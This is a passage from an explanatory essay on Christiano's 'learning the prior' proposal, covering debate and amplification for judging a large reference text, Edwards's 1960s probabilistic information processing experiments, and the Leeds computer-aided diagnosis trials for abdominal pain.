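The 90% forecast loses more because it allows only a 10% chance for an outcome that occurs 30% of the time. The texts that imply 50% gain about 0.071 per item over the others. If people start with no preference and the event happens in 700 of 1,000 cases, the odds in favour of 50% reach about 10 to the power of 31 to 1. Even if people had initially preferred 90% by a million to one, about 194 items would reverse that preference on average. After that, the system will keep forecasting 50% however many more cases it sees, and will assign a probability of almost 1 to having the best text.

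In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a posterior based on a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, what the prior allows and the true process. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that for independent observations from a single source, the posterior concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses close to the best one and that the set of hypotheses not be too complex.

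The posterior need not settle on a single hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which it never converges. A fair coin shows how this can happen if the only available hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% or 70% of the time. Both are equally wrong, so the evidence favours neither on average. But after 10,000 tosses, heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of roughly 10 to the power of 37 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. Later tosses will eventually reverse these odds, and such reversals will continue forever.

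A wrong model can still give correct answers to some questions. Kleijn and van der Vaart show this for regression, in which a statistician estimates how the average of one quantity depends on another. Under suitable conditions, a statistician who wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve can still learn the correct relationship from enough data. Whether a false assumption makes a forecast wrong depends on whether it affects the quantity that people want to know.

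Texts that express uncertainty could also help. If the search scores readers' overall forecasts, a text that gives equal weight to 50% and 90% will score better than both others, because it leads readers to forecast 70%. The forecast in the example therefore stays wrong permanently only if no such text is available or people don't read it this way.

The distinction between a text and people's reading of it matters because the data affect them differently. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and people tend to exaggerate written probabilities. They forecast 90% when a text gives the frequency as 70%, and 70% when it gives 60%. The first text is true, but the search will select the second because it leads people to the right forecasts. This works for questions like those in D, but if a new question asks how many times the event will happen in 1,000 cases, people may simply multiply and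 answer 600 instead of 700.

In this example, the data made it possible to work around people's misreading but did not correct it. The recorded answers affect only the choice of Z, so people's reading of Z stays the same however much data the developers add.

Developers could let people practise on the recorded answers, which would probably improve their reading. But some of what people learned from D would then be in their heads instead of in Z, where others could judge how plausible it was. Practice would also take human time, and the method was meant partly to avoid years of it.

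### A library that nobody reads

Christiano proposes to overcome the limit on length with amplification or debate, so that Z can be a whole library of facts and rules of thumb. To make a forecast, two AI systems would debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, each quoting short passages to support its case. A human judge would decide between them after reading only those passages. The network f would then learn to predict the results of such debates, and its forecasts could draw on far more material than the judge had read.

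In the example of the 5,000 towns, this would be fairly simple. A debater could quote the row for the relevant town, and its opponent could point out if it had quoted the wrong one. In harder cases, a forecast may depend on thousands of passages, and the judge has to rely on the debaters to show how they fit together.

The library might contain trillions of words, which a model would produce on request. Christiano doubted that a library of plain text would work and preferred a tree that breaks each complicated idea into slightly simpler ones until a person can understand them directly. If every idea had ten parts, twelve levels would be enough for a trillion simple statements, but a person could follow one line of explanation from top to bottom in twelve steps.

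For this to work, amplification and debate would have to meet a higher standard than usual, giving the right prior for Z as well as the right forecasts from it. Christiano thought this added only slightly to what they must do, because answering questions correctly already requires good judgements of plausibility. He also wrote that it remained to be seen whether the two procedures would work at all.

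*Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that the prior is the harder part. A person identifying a dog might need only the passages on similar dogs, but the formula for choosing Z requires judging the whole library. On the simplest interpretation, the library's prior is the probability that every statement in it is true. If a library contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000, but if the statements are either all true or all false, it is 99%.

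These two cases differ by about ten points in the search's score, or about 10,000 points for a library of a million statements. An error that large could easily outweigh the evidence for one library over another. People therefore need to know how the statements depend on one another, but a person can consider only a few at a time.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who helped develop debate, asked whether judgements about small groups of statements might be enough. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that they sometimes aren't. The statements that a roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a probability of one half. Any two of them are both true only when the roll is 1, which makes all three true, so each pair and the full set have a probability of one quarter. If we replace the last statement with "2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and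 pairs stay the same, but all three can't be true together. A debater that quoted only the probabilities for pairs could make an impossible set of claims look plausible.

Dividing the library into separate topics may not avoid this, because there may be no clear place to draw a boundary. Irving pointed out that a language model may be able to move from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes by small steps, with each sentence closely related to the next. He and Shah agreed that progress would require understanding when shortcuts of this kind fail, so that developers could allow a margin for error. Using debate on a very large Z therefore remains an open problem, even if debate works well for individual forecasts.

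### Can the data be compressed into a usable core?

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader suggested that the method depends on a "distilled core assumption", namely that D can be compressed into a much smaller set of main insights. For example, D might record the movements of the planets, and Z might state the laws of physics. Amplification and debate were supposed to make this assumption unnecessary by allowing a very large Z. The reader objected that a person who uses them relies on neural networks, so she might again be trusting networks on unfamiliar questions.

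Christiano replied that developers should never train the helpers only on D and then use them on D*. They could train separate helpers for the two sets or train the same ones on both. The reader accepted this but asked why the helpers should use Z at all, since if they can handle an enormous library, perhaps they could handle D directly. Christiano answered that they would still need a way of using D that was at least as useful as training a network on it and created no new safety problems. The reader found this "compelling, though not decisive".

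Christiano agreed with the reader about the compression. A trained network's weights are already a compressed version of D, and the method only has to compete with that network, so he expected Z to be about as large as the weights. This is a good argument that a compact core exists, but it doesn't show that a person could use it. Someone reading 250 numbers a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 33 years to read a billion weights once, and would probably understand very little of them.

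Christiano's main reservation was that finding a usable core seemed very hard, and might only be the original problem in another form. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says he wrote this about a year after his original post. By then he no longer favoured a huge text produced by another model, and wanted to start with a person who had plenty of time to study a Z as large as the network. If that worked, he expected the extension to people with limited time to be straightforward.

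Irving reached a similar view in 2022, writing that a Z made of network weights was a likely endpoint. Z could then hold as much information as an ordinary network, which would remove one reason for the gap between the system and such a network. People would still have to understand what the weights meant well enough to judge whether they were plausible and to make forecasts from them.

### Christiano's later view

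In his interview with Filan, Christiano said he thought that whatever an AI learned to do through amplification or debate could ultimately be broken down into pieces that a person could do alone. He called this a crude upper bound on these methods and acknowledged that others might dispute it. The bound is far above the level of one person, because the number of pieces can be enormous. For instance, if a person can recognise a good answer, enough people trying different possibilities will eventually find one.

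But some questions can't be answered just by dividing them up. Christiano's example was the height of the Eiffel Tower. A million people with no information about the tower could not work out its height by splitting the question into smaller ones, because somebody has to look at the tower or a record of it. A neural network learns many such facts from its training data. People can also divide up the learning, but only if they go through all that data, and an AI that has learned the tower's height may not know how to look it up.

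He added a search for Z, which he now called a reference manual, for this reason. The manual would supply facts that people couldn't derive by reasoning, and they could divide the remaining work among themselves. The standard for the system would become a large team whose members all had the manual and took it as given, instead of one person with a few pages of notes.

He was much less hopeful about writing the manual in words, and told Filan, "You're completely screwed if that manual is in text". One of his examples was a network that simulates the movements of atoms with a billion numbers. Searching for a text that contained all those numbers would be much harder than training the network. Even with the simulation, a user might know where every atom was and still be unable to tell where the people were. Another example was an image classifier that had learned that a certain kind of curve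 often belongs to a book. That connection can be described in words, but the description would be much longer than the network's version.

By then, Christiano was working on how to translate between a network's way of representing the world and a person's. He still hoped that training could find knowledge in a form people could use, and that this would be easier than finding an AI with the same knowledge and hostile aims. He said it was very unclear whether this could be done.

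## People judge each item and a computer combines them: experiments of the 1960s

In learning the prior, people would judge how probable each answer is under a given text, and a computer would combine the judgements. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed a similar division of work for military intelligence in 1962. He had found that people who receive new evidence usually revise their opinions in the right direction but by less than Bayes's rule requires, a tendency he called conservatism. His remedy was the Probabilistic Information Processing system (PIP), in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and a computer multiplies the ratios.

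### Poker chips from an unknown bag

The usual experiment on conservatism used two bookbags full of poker chips. For example, one bag might be 70% blue and 30% red, and the other the reverse. The experimenter chose a bag by tossing a coin, then drew chips from it one at a time, replacing each before drawing the next. After each draw, a participant estimated the probability that it was the mostly blue bag.

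A blue chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly blue one by 70/30, or about 2.33, and a red chip divides them by the same number. If the first six chips are five blue and one red, the red chip cancels one of the blue ones, leaving four. The odds are then 2.33 to the fourth power, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

People usually give a much lower figure. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an experiment in which one colour was sometimes ahead by up to 25 chips. If the bags are split 60–40, a lead of 25 makes the correct odds about 25,000 to 1, but people gave probabilities of 80% to 90%. A person who says 85%, which is odds of less than 6 to 1, gives each chip about a sixth of its proper logarithmic weight.

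The size of the error depends on how informative each chip is. Lawrence Phillips and Edwards calculated the average weight that 12 people gave to each chip when they stated their opinions as odds on a logarithmic scale. The table applies those weights to a case where one colour is ahead by four chips.

| Split of colours in the bags | Weight people gave each chip | Correct probability | Probability at that weight |
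|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1.42 | 69% | 76% |
| 70–30 | 0.52 | 97% | 85% |
| 85–15 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 90% |

With the 55–45 bags, people drew conclusions that were too strong. An earlier report, *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), likewise found that people did this only when each item provided very little information.

### How PIP divides the work

One of Edwards's examples was a centre that watches for a missile attack. In PIP, an expert who receives a report would estimate how much more likely that report is if Russia is about to attack than if peace will continue. She would leave the probability of an attack to the computer, which would multiply the current odds by her ratio.

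Edwards at first wanted people to estimate the probability of each item under each hypothesis, but when he and his colleagues tried this, irrelevant details affected the answers. One invented report described a cake decorated with candied flowers. Changing "flowers" to "edelweiss" makes the report more specific, and so less probable, whether or not a war is coming. This lowers both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, so Edwards asked for ratios from then on.

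Edwards thought developers could choose almost any starting odds not too close to zero or certainty, because a steady flow of reports would soon outweigh the prior. PIP can't think of new hypotheses, so people have to supply the list. It therefore eases only one part of the computational limit, the difficulty of combining many pieces of evidence.

### Simulated bombs

In *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, Kaplan and Newman (1963) describe an early test they ran at the System Development Corporation, a research contractor in California. They told 18 undergraduates that an enemy had aimed 40 bombs at one type of target, either military, industrial or civilian. For each bomb, the students saw a map of the targets and where the bomb had landed.

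Each student used the same materials in two conditions. In one, she directly estimated the probability of each enemy strategy, using everything she had seen so far. In the other, she assumed each strategy in turn and estimated the probability that the bomb would land where it did, and a computer combined her estimates.

Both methods gave the highest probability to the correct strategy. The computer's probabilities for it were higher and rose faster in eight of the nine combinations of target type and bombing accuracy. Less accurate bombing reduced the students' direct estimates but made little difference to the computer's results.

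Kaplan and Newman acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair to the direct estimates. They hadn't required the three probabilities to add up to 100%, so they scaled them afterwards. A student who wrote 70%, 40% and 30% would have ended up with 50% for her favourite. Students often said they were quite sure of the answer but wrote down only 60% or 70%. The evidence was also very strong, with correct ratios of 60 to 1 or more within the first few bombs, so the computer could reach near certainty even if the students' ratios were far too small.

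A second study by Kaplan, Newman and Sarah Lichtenstein used a more complicated bombing task, and PIP did slightly worse than direct estimates. In his 1966 report, Edwards attributes this to the students replacing the intended task with a simpler one.

### An invented world in 1975

The largest test of PIP, which Edwards and three colleagues published in 1968, used evidence much more like a real analyst's. They wrote a 50-page history of an invented world up to 1975 and trained students in it for about ten hours. They then gave a difficult exam and kept the 36 highest scorers, all male students at Michigan. Two later dropped out of the experiment.

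Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 items. The items came from a radar warning system, spies and diplomats, and satellite photographs. A typical item reported that two squadrons of submarines had left Vladivostok and submerged, probably on routine exercises. Every scenario began with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each of five possible wars. After each item, the student compared each war with continued peace.

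There were four groups:

- Eight students gave likelihood ratios for the current item, and a computer multiplied them (PIP).
- Ten students kept a running estimate of the odds, using the same levers and logarithmic scales.
- Six students kept a running estimate of the probability of each war.
- Ten students named a fair price for insurance that would pay 100 units if the war broke out. Edwards meant this to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the evidence and decides what to do.

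The groups largely agreed about which scenarios pointed towards war, and PIP's final odds correlated with those of the other groups at about 0.86 to 0.90. But PIP's odds moved much further. On a logarithmic scale, the running-odds group's odds moved 42% as far as PIP's, the probability group's 39% and the insurance group's 27%. Edwards used the fitted lines to calculate what each group would conclude from the same evidence.

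| PIP | Running odds | Probabilities | Insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for war | 4.6 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for war |
| 19 to 1 for war | 2.0 to 1 for war | 2.4 to 1 for war | 1.2 to 1 for war |
| even | 1.7 to 1 for peace | 1.3 to 1 for peace | 1.9 to 1 for peace |
| 19 to 1 for peace | 6.0 to 1 for peace | 4.0 to 1 for peace | 4.2 to 1 for peace |
| 99 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

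The top rows are uncertain because they probably extend the lines beyond most of the data. The scale on the plots is marked only up to 10 to 1 in favour of war. Edwards also claimed that PIP was close to 400% more efficient than the insurance group, but the slope he reports implies about 270%.

Most items gave the students almost no information, and in every group about nine judgements in ten left the odds nearly unchanged. The difference came from the moderately informative items. Out of 5,400 judgements each, the PIP students gave about 105 ratios larger than 2 on average, compared with 16 or fewer in the other groups.

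### What the comparison isolates

Every group read the same items, started from the same odds and relied on human judgement, so PIP's advantage can't come from a better prior or more evidence. The main difference between the groups was whether a person or a computer combined the judgements. If PIP's answers were also more accurate, a computer could draw better conclusions than people even when people made every judgement about the evidence.

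The groups also consisted of different students, and those who estimated running odds could see their current totals, while the PIP students could not. In a follow-up, 11 of the students estimated ratios, but only six could see the running result. The final odds of those six moved about 65% as far as those of the other five. Edwards thought students who could see the total were adjusting their ratios to get the result they wanted.

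It is harder to show that PIP was more accurate. Nobody knew the correct odds, because people had written the items rather than drawing them from a known random process. The groups also sometimes disagreed about direction. When PIP's odds in favour of peace rose from 5:1 to 19:1, the probability and insurance groups moved slightly towards war. Edwards considered the more extreme system better because it needed less evidence to reach the shared conclusion. That is reasonable if the PIP students weighted the items correctly, but if they gave them too much weight, the more cautious groups may have been closer to the correct odds.

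### A test with known answers

Phillips, whose dissertation appears in the same report, used a task with known answers. He had a computer count how often six editors of a student newspaper had used each of 30 pairs of letters at the beginnings and ends of words. For example, "th" was about 12 times as common at the beginning as at the end. He then asked each editor to estimate this ratio for each pair.

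In another task, the editors imagined one bag holding all the pairs that had started a word and a second bag holding all those that had ended one. They saw ten pairs drawn from one bag and revised their odds after each. Their final odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds when the pairs came from the bag of beginnings, and less than a thousandth when they came from the bag of endings. The editors barely changed their odds after most pairs, except for obvious clues such as "th" and "he".

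When Phillips multiplied the editors' separate estimates of the ratios, the resulting odds favored the wrong bag in one set and were more extreme than the correct odds in another. The cause was a small but consistent bias towards beginnings. One editor overstated every ratio in that direction by a factor of about 1.7, which over ten items multiplies the odds by about 230. After Phillips corrected for this bias, the multiplied odds fell between the editors' own odds and the correct ones.

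Phillips concluded that people both misjudge single items and combine them badly. PIP corrects the combining but compounds any bias in the judgments of single items. Phillips could measure that bias only because he knew the true ratios, which an intelligence analyst would not know.

### Three explanations of conservatism

Suppose that six items each have a true ratio of 3, so the correct odds are 729 to 1. If people judge each ratio to be 2 but combine the ratios correctly, they will reach 64 to 1. A computer that multiplies their ratios will get the same answer, so PIP will have no advantage. If people judge each item correctly but combine the items badly, only PIP will reach 729 to 1.

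The third possibility is that people judge and combine the items correctly but avoid writing down extreme numbers. PIP will again reach 729 to 1, because nobody has to write a number larger than 3. In that case the computer has only helped people express what they already believed, not reasoned better than they did. The insurance group's prices suggest that the form of the answer does matter. They were equivalent to probabilities, but they moved only about two-thirds as far as the probabilities that other students stated directly.

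*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reviewed the evidence for each view. Several experiments suggested misjudgement, because people spread probability too evenly across the samples a bag could produce, and their revisions improved as these estimates became more accurate. Edwards objected that people in these experiments had usually judged whole samples instead of single items, so they might have been combining evidence badly there too. Studies of military simulations, medical diagnosis and laboratory tasks supported the view that people combine evidence badly, because multiplying people's ratios came closer to the correct answer than their own final odds did.

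Du Charme thought that neither explanation accounted for why people were often nearly correct about the first item in a sequence. He showed 26 students a series of heights and asked for the odds that they came from American men rather than American women. By his figures for the two populations, a height of 68 inches favours men by about 6 to 1, and a height of 72 inches by about 120 to 1.

The students' odds were close to correct until they reached about 10 to 1 in either direction, and were too cautious beyond that. They were also too cautious after the first height in a sequence when that height was very informative. Bad combining can't explain this error, because the odds started at 1 to 1 and the students had nothing to combine the first height with.

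The same height also had less effect when the odds were already high, by an average factor of 1.47. Du Charme calculated that if a person's odds had passed 10 to 1, then after another six items a machine that multiplied single ratios would have odds about ten times as large as the person's. This could explain part of PIP's success even if people did not fail to combine evidence.

When Du Charme started the students at odds of 100 to 1, they remained nearly correct up to almost 1,000 to 1, so a dislike of large numbers is not the whole explanation. They also seemed to resist moving far from their starting odds. It is unclear how much this differs from a failure to combine evidence, except when there is only one item.

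### When items depend on one another

PIP, like Christiano's formula, assumes that the items are independent given the hypothesis. Suppose a news agency reports troop movements with a probability of 80% if an attack is coming and 20% if it is not, so its report multiplies the odds of an attack by 4. Half the time, a second agency copies the first, and otherwise it makes its own enquiries, with the same probabilities. Once the first has reported movements, the second will do so with a probability of 90% if an attack is coming and 60% if not, so its report multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If ten agencies each copy the one before half the time in this way, and all report movements, the reports together should multiply the odds by about 154. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by over a million.

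Ignoring dependence can also make evidence look too weak. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land on one side 90% of the time, but we don't know which side. A single head is equally likely under both hypotheses, so its ratio is 1, and multiplying ten such ratios still gives 1. But ten heads in a row are about 180 times as probable if the coin is biased. The flips are dependent because the bias hypothesis is vague about which side is favoured, and each head is evidence about which side that would be. Edwards's students faced this problem with their fifth possible war, which was described only as "some other major conflict".

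Edwards's solution was to have the estimator judge each item in light of the earlier ones that bear on it. This gives the correct answer if she does it well, but she then has to do some of the work that PIP was meant to take away. The 1975 experiment avoided the difficulty by using items that had little to do with one another. Edwards called this by far the experiment's least realistic feature and accepted that it might have favoured PIP. He cited a simulation at Ohio State University as a sign that PIP would still do best with unfolding events, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

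Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, suggest that conservatism may come from experience with dependent evidence. In ordinary life, successive reports often repeat one another, so people learn to give later ones less weight. This habit serves them well there, but it makes them look conservative when they judge a bag of poker chips. If Winkler and Murphy are right, a system that removes this caution could make people's conclusions worse outside the laboratory.

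Several researchers tested people with dependent items, including David Gustafson, David Schum and colleagues, and Domas and Peterson. Winkler and Murphy group these experiments with others in which the source of the data changed over time or was unreliable. They report that these features frequently reduced or eliminated conservatism. This supports their explanation, although their summary doesn't separate the effect of dependence from the others. They add that most of these tasks were still artificial.

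### What became of the programme

The US Air Force contract that paid for the 1975 experiment ended in 1966, after a shorter programme than Edwards had planned. Some of the remaining work continued with other Air Force money. In *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1971), he still maintained that the approach worked, but added that nobody had begun to ask whether it worked better than the main alternative, fitting a statistical formula to a skilled person's judgements.

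Edwards had also become more worried about dependence. In a large organisation, one analyst identifies a tank in a photograph, another concludes that tanks are gathering, and a third predicts an attack. Each treats the conclusion from the level below as fresh evidence, and he wrote that such systems will typically be overconfident at the top. Methods for dealing with this existed, but nobody was using them yet. Other researchers had begun to ask whether conservatism existed outside the laboratory at all, and Winkler and Murphy considered its cause unsettled.

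Edwards had always thought that human estimates were the best source of likelihood ratios only in some fields. Where the same situation recurs often enough to count how often each sign accompanies each condition, he thought the counts were clearly better. He expected to find such counts mainly in medicine, where doctors in Leeds later provided a direct comparison of the two methods.

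## Diagnosing abdominal pain in Leeds: doctors' estimates against patient records

Medicine has true frequencies to check people's estimates against, unlike the invented world that students judged in the PIP experiments. In the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his team at the University of Leeds wrote a program that used Bayes's rule to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. They tried it with counts from past patients and with probabilities that doctors had estimated.

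The program chose among seven diagnoses. Six were diseases: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, an inflamed pancreas, a blocked small bowel, a perforated ulcer and diverticular disease, which affects small pouches in the wall of the bowel. The seventh, non-specific abdominal pain, meant that doctors found no cause, or only a minor one that needed no surgery. These seven covered 97% of the patients in the first trial.

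A doctor recorded the patient's history and the results of a physical examination, and the computer calculated the probability of each diagnosis. The team first checked whether different doctors recorded the same things in the same way. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman's 1999 commentary on the work, the team left out items that doctors interpreted very differently and defined the rest precisely.

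### A worked diagnosis

For each disease, the program starts with the prior, which is the share of patients who have that disease. It multiplies the prior by the likelihoods, which are the frequencies of each of the patient's findings among people with the disease. It then divides each disease's product by the sum of the products for all the diseases to get the posterior probability.

The table uses invented counts for 600 past patients and only three diagnoses. Rebound tenderness is pain when the doctor presses on the abdomen and suddenly lets go.

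| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Inflamed gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past patients | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Pain in the lower right abdomen | 75% | 30% | 5% |
| Loss of appetite | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Rebound tenderness | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.126 | 0.0225 | 0.00105 |
| Probability if a patient has all three findings | 84% | 15% | 1% |

Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the findings are independent among people with the same disease. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call this the "Simple Bayes" model and note that most diagnosis programs of their time used it. But findings often occur together, because an inflamed abdomen tends to cause several kinds of tenderness at once. The program's probabilities were therefore probably too extreme, although it could still rank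 the right disease first. The Leeds trials scored the program only on which disease it ranked first, so their accuracy figures don't show whether its probabilities were right.

### The first trial

The first trial covered 304 patients admitted to the General Infirmary in Leeds between January and December 1971. A registrar, a doctor partway through surgical training, recorded the findings, and the researchers entered them into the computer. They did not show the program's answer to the clinical team at the time because it might have influenced treatment. They later compared every diagnosis with the final one, which often came from an operation.

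| | Patients diagnosed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| House surgeons (the most junior doctors) | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see each patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |

The program got 25 cases wrong by this count. Eight of those patients had conditions not on its list, and for two others the doctors couldn't agree on which findings to enter.

The registrars are the most direct comparison, because the program used the findings they had recorded. The senior doctors often had better evidence, since they might see a patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. They still did worse than the program, so its advantage did not come from having more information about the patient. The program did, however, have counts from hundreds of earlier cases.

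The senior doctors were worse than the program at telling appendicitis from non-specific pain. They diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. Caution could help to explain this difference, because a burst appendix can kill, so a careful surgeon might diagnose appendicitis when it is only fairly likely. But extra caution should also have led the doctors to miss fewer real cases, and they missed ten of the 85, while the program missed one.

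The program combined the findings by a fixed rule and used better data on how often each finding occurs. Either advantage could explain its lead. A second trial used the same rule with different data.

### The same program with doctors' numbers

Collecting records from hundreds of patients is slow and expensive. Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) argued in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* that the shortage of such records was holding back computer diagnosis, and proposed using physicians' estimates of the probabilities instead. If these estimates were good enough, a hospital could set up a program without a large survey.

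*Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) reports a test in Leeds on 472 patients with acute abdominal pain. A program analysed each patient twice, once using data from 600 past patients and once using probabilities that a group of six clinicians had estimated. The patients and the method of calculation were the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the probabilities.

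Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates than with patient records. The calculation could not correct errors in the estimates, and the team concluded that the program still needed large surveys of real patients.

This helps show how much of the program's usual lead over doctors came from the records. In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients, for whom the program was right 91.5% of the time and the senior doctor 81.2%. We can divide that lead of about ten points into what the program would gain over doctors by using their own estimates consistently, and what it would then gain by replacing the estimates with records. The program was significantly more accurate with records than with estimates, so at least some of the lead came from the records. The calculation may also have contributed, because a program can do worse with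 estimates than with records and still beat the people who supplied the estimates.

We also can't tell from the result why the estimates were worse. The clinicians may have lacked evidence because they had seen too few patients with some of the diseases. They may also have had plenty of evidence but failed to make good use of it, because they remembered the striking cases best or had trouble turning their experience into percentages.

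Records can also give poor estimates when a disease is rare. Only four of the 304 patients in the first trial had diverticular disease. At that rate, 600 past patients would include about eight with the disease. If half of all people with the disease have a certain finding, it could easily appear in as few as two of those eight or as many as six, so the estimated frequency could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. An experienced doctor's estimate might be closer. If the finding appeared in none of the eight, an uncorrected count would give it a frequency of zero, and the program would then rule out diverticular disease in every patient with that finding.

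### Estimates of symptoms as well as diseases

The second version of the program needs mostly likelihoods from doctors, so it would be a mistake to describe it as a human prior with a computer's reasoning. A program that covers seven diagnoses and 30 yes-or-no findings needs seven priors (the share of patients with each disease) and 210 likelihoods (how often each finding occurs in each disease).

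Doctors can be wrong about priors. Dolan, Bordley and Mushlin (1986) gave 104 clinicians seven written case summaries and asked for the prior probability of a disease in each. Even in the case with the least disagreement, the answers ranged from 2% to 82%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a more recent paper, surveyed 414 doctors in Istanbul. Their median estimate for breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%, so the estimate overstated the odds by a factor of about 55.

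But errors in likelihoods can matter as much, because the program multiplies several of them together. Suppose a patient has lost her appetite and has rebound tenderness, but her pain is not in the lower right abdomen. With the frequencies in the table, the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain are

30/60 × 25/70 × 80/50 × 70/25 = 0.8,

so non-specific pain is slightly more likely. Now suppose that doctors think rebound tenderness occurs in only 10% of patients with non-specific pain, when it really occurs in 25%. The last fraction becomes 70/10, the odds become 2 to 1, and the program diagnoses appendicitis. The doctors' prior was exactly right, and one wrong likelihood changed the answer.

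In a veterinary case in *Bayesian Decision Analysis* (2022), the likelihoods moved the conclusions far from the priors. Before considering the findings, each outside clinician thought the animal had most likely swallowed a foreign object, with probabilities from 30% to 60%. They also estimated how often each finding would occur with each disease. When the researchers applied Bayes's rule to each clinician's own numbers, the probability of a foreign object was never above 7%. The most likely diagnosis now differed between clinicians, with probabilities of 59% for one kind of stomach inflammation, 92% for lymphoma and 93% for a bacterial infection. Some of the clinicians' estimates had differed markedly, both of how common these other diseases were and of how often certain findings occurred. For instance, one clinician thought the stomach inflammation ten times as likely as another did before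 considering the findings.

More patients would not have corrected such errors in the Leeds program. When it ran on the clinicians' estimates, it used each new patient's data to diagnose that patient, but not to revise the estimates. If the clinicians had estimated the frequency of rebound tenderness at 10%, the estimate would have stayed at 10% after a million patients.

We can treat the same estimate as a prior instead. Suppose a doctor thinks that 10% of patients with non-specific pain have rebound tenderness, and gives this belief as much weight as 20 observed patients, two of whom had it. The hospital then counts 360 patients with non-specific pain and finds rebound tenderness in 90. Her revised estimate is 92 out of 380, or about 24%, which is close to the 25% the hospital found. The doctor's estimate would be most useful for rare diseases such as diverticular disease, where the counts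 are least reliable.

Whether learning the prior would behave this way depends on where the frequencies come from. If Z includes how often rebound tenderness occurs with each disease, the records can correct it. Those 360 patients' records would favour a text that gives 25% over one that gives 10% by more than 100 trillion to 1, enough to outweigh even a strong human preference for 10%. But if Z leaves the frequencies out and people supply them from memory as they make their forecasts, the system is in the same position as the Leeds program with clinicians' estimates. At best, the search could find a text that happened to offset the mistake. The objection that a system is capped at human level is therefore much stronger when people supply fixed likelihoods than when they supply only a prior.

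### Better doctors, for a while

The Leeds doctors' results improved during the trial. De Dombal and colleagues report that the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and that operations that found nothing needing surgery also became much less common. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels.

They suggest that doctors benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of recording findings for a computer. If so, some errors in ordinary practice came from gathering evidence badly, which neither a better prior nor a better calculation would fix. The comparison between doctors and the program is also harder to interpret, because the doctors probably diagnosed better during the trial than at other times. The program would probably have done worse with ordinary notes too, since it depended on the findings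 the doctors recorded.

A much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), measured some of these effects separately. It covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals, 4,075 before the hospitals introduced the program and 12,662 afterwards. The first doctor to see a patient, usually a junior one, correctly diagnosed 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after.

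In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different kinds of help. Doctors who used only a structured form for recording findings improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who also had a computer reached 64.8%. In the groups that also received feedback on their performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. More than half of the improvement with forms and computers therefore came with the forms alone, without any calculation of probabilities.

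These were mostly comparisons over time, and the researchers did not assign patients to the program at random. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Adams and colleagues tried to allow for this by introducing the changes at different times in those four hospitals.

### Other hospitals

The program was much less accurate in this study than it had been in Leeds. It now used data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries, ten times as many as in the second Leeds trial, but its most probable diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the 5,739 cases for which the researchers had both its answer and the final diagnosis. The choice of cases explains part of the difference. Doctors did not always use the computer when they thought a diagnosis was obvious, and including those cases raised the program's accuracy to just over 70%. Also, registrars recorded the findings used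 in the original trial, while the later study relied on more junior doctors.

Differences between hospitals are another likely reason. Hasman explains that the mix of patients depends on local referral arrangements, so the right priors vary from place to place. In the multicentre study, before the program arrived, 304 of 600 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds had non-specific pain, compared with 1,085 of 1,611 at Whipps Cross Hospital in London. The odds of non-specific pain were therefore about 1 to 1 in Leeds and about 2 to 1 in London. A program with the Leeds figures would get these odds wrong by a factor of two for every patient in London, although the hospital could correct this by counting its own cases.

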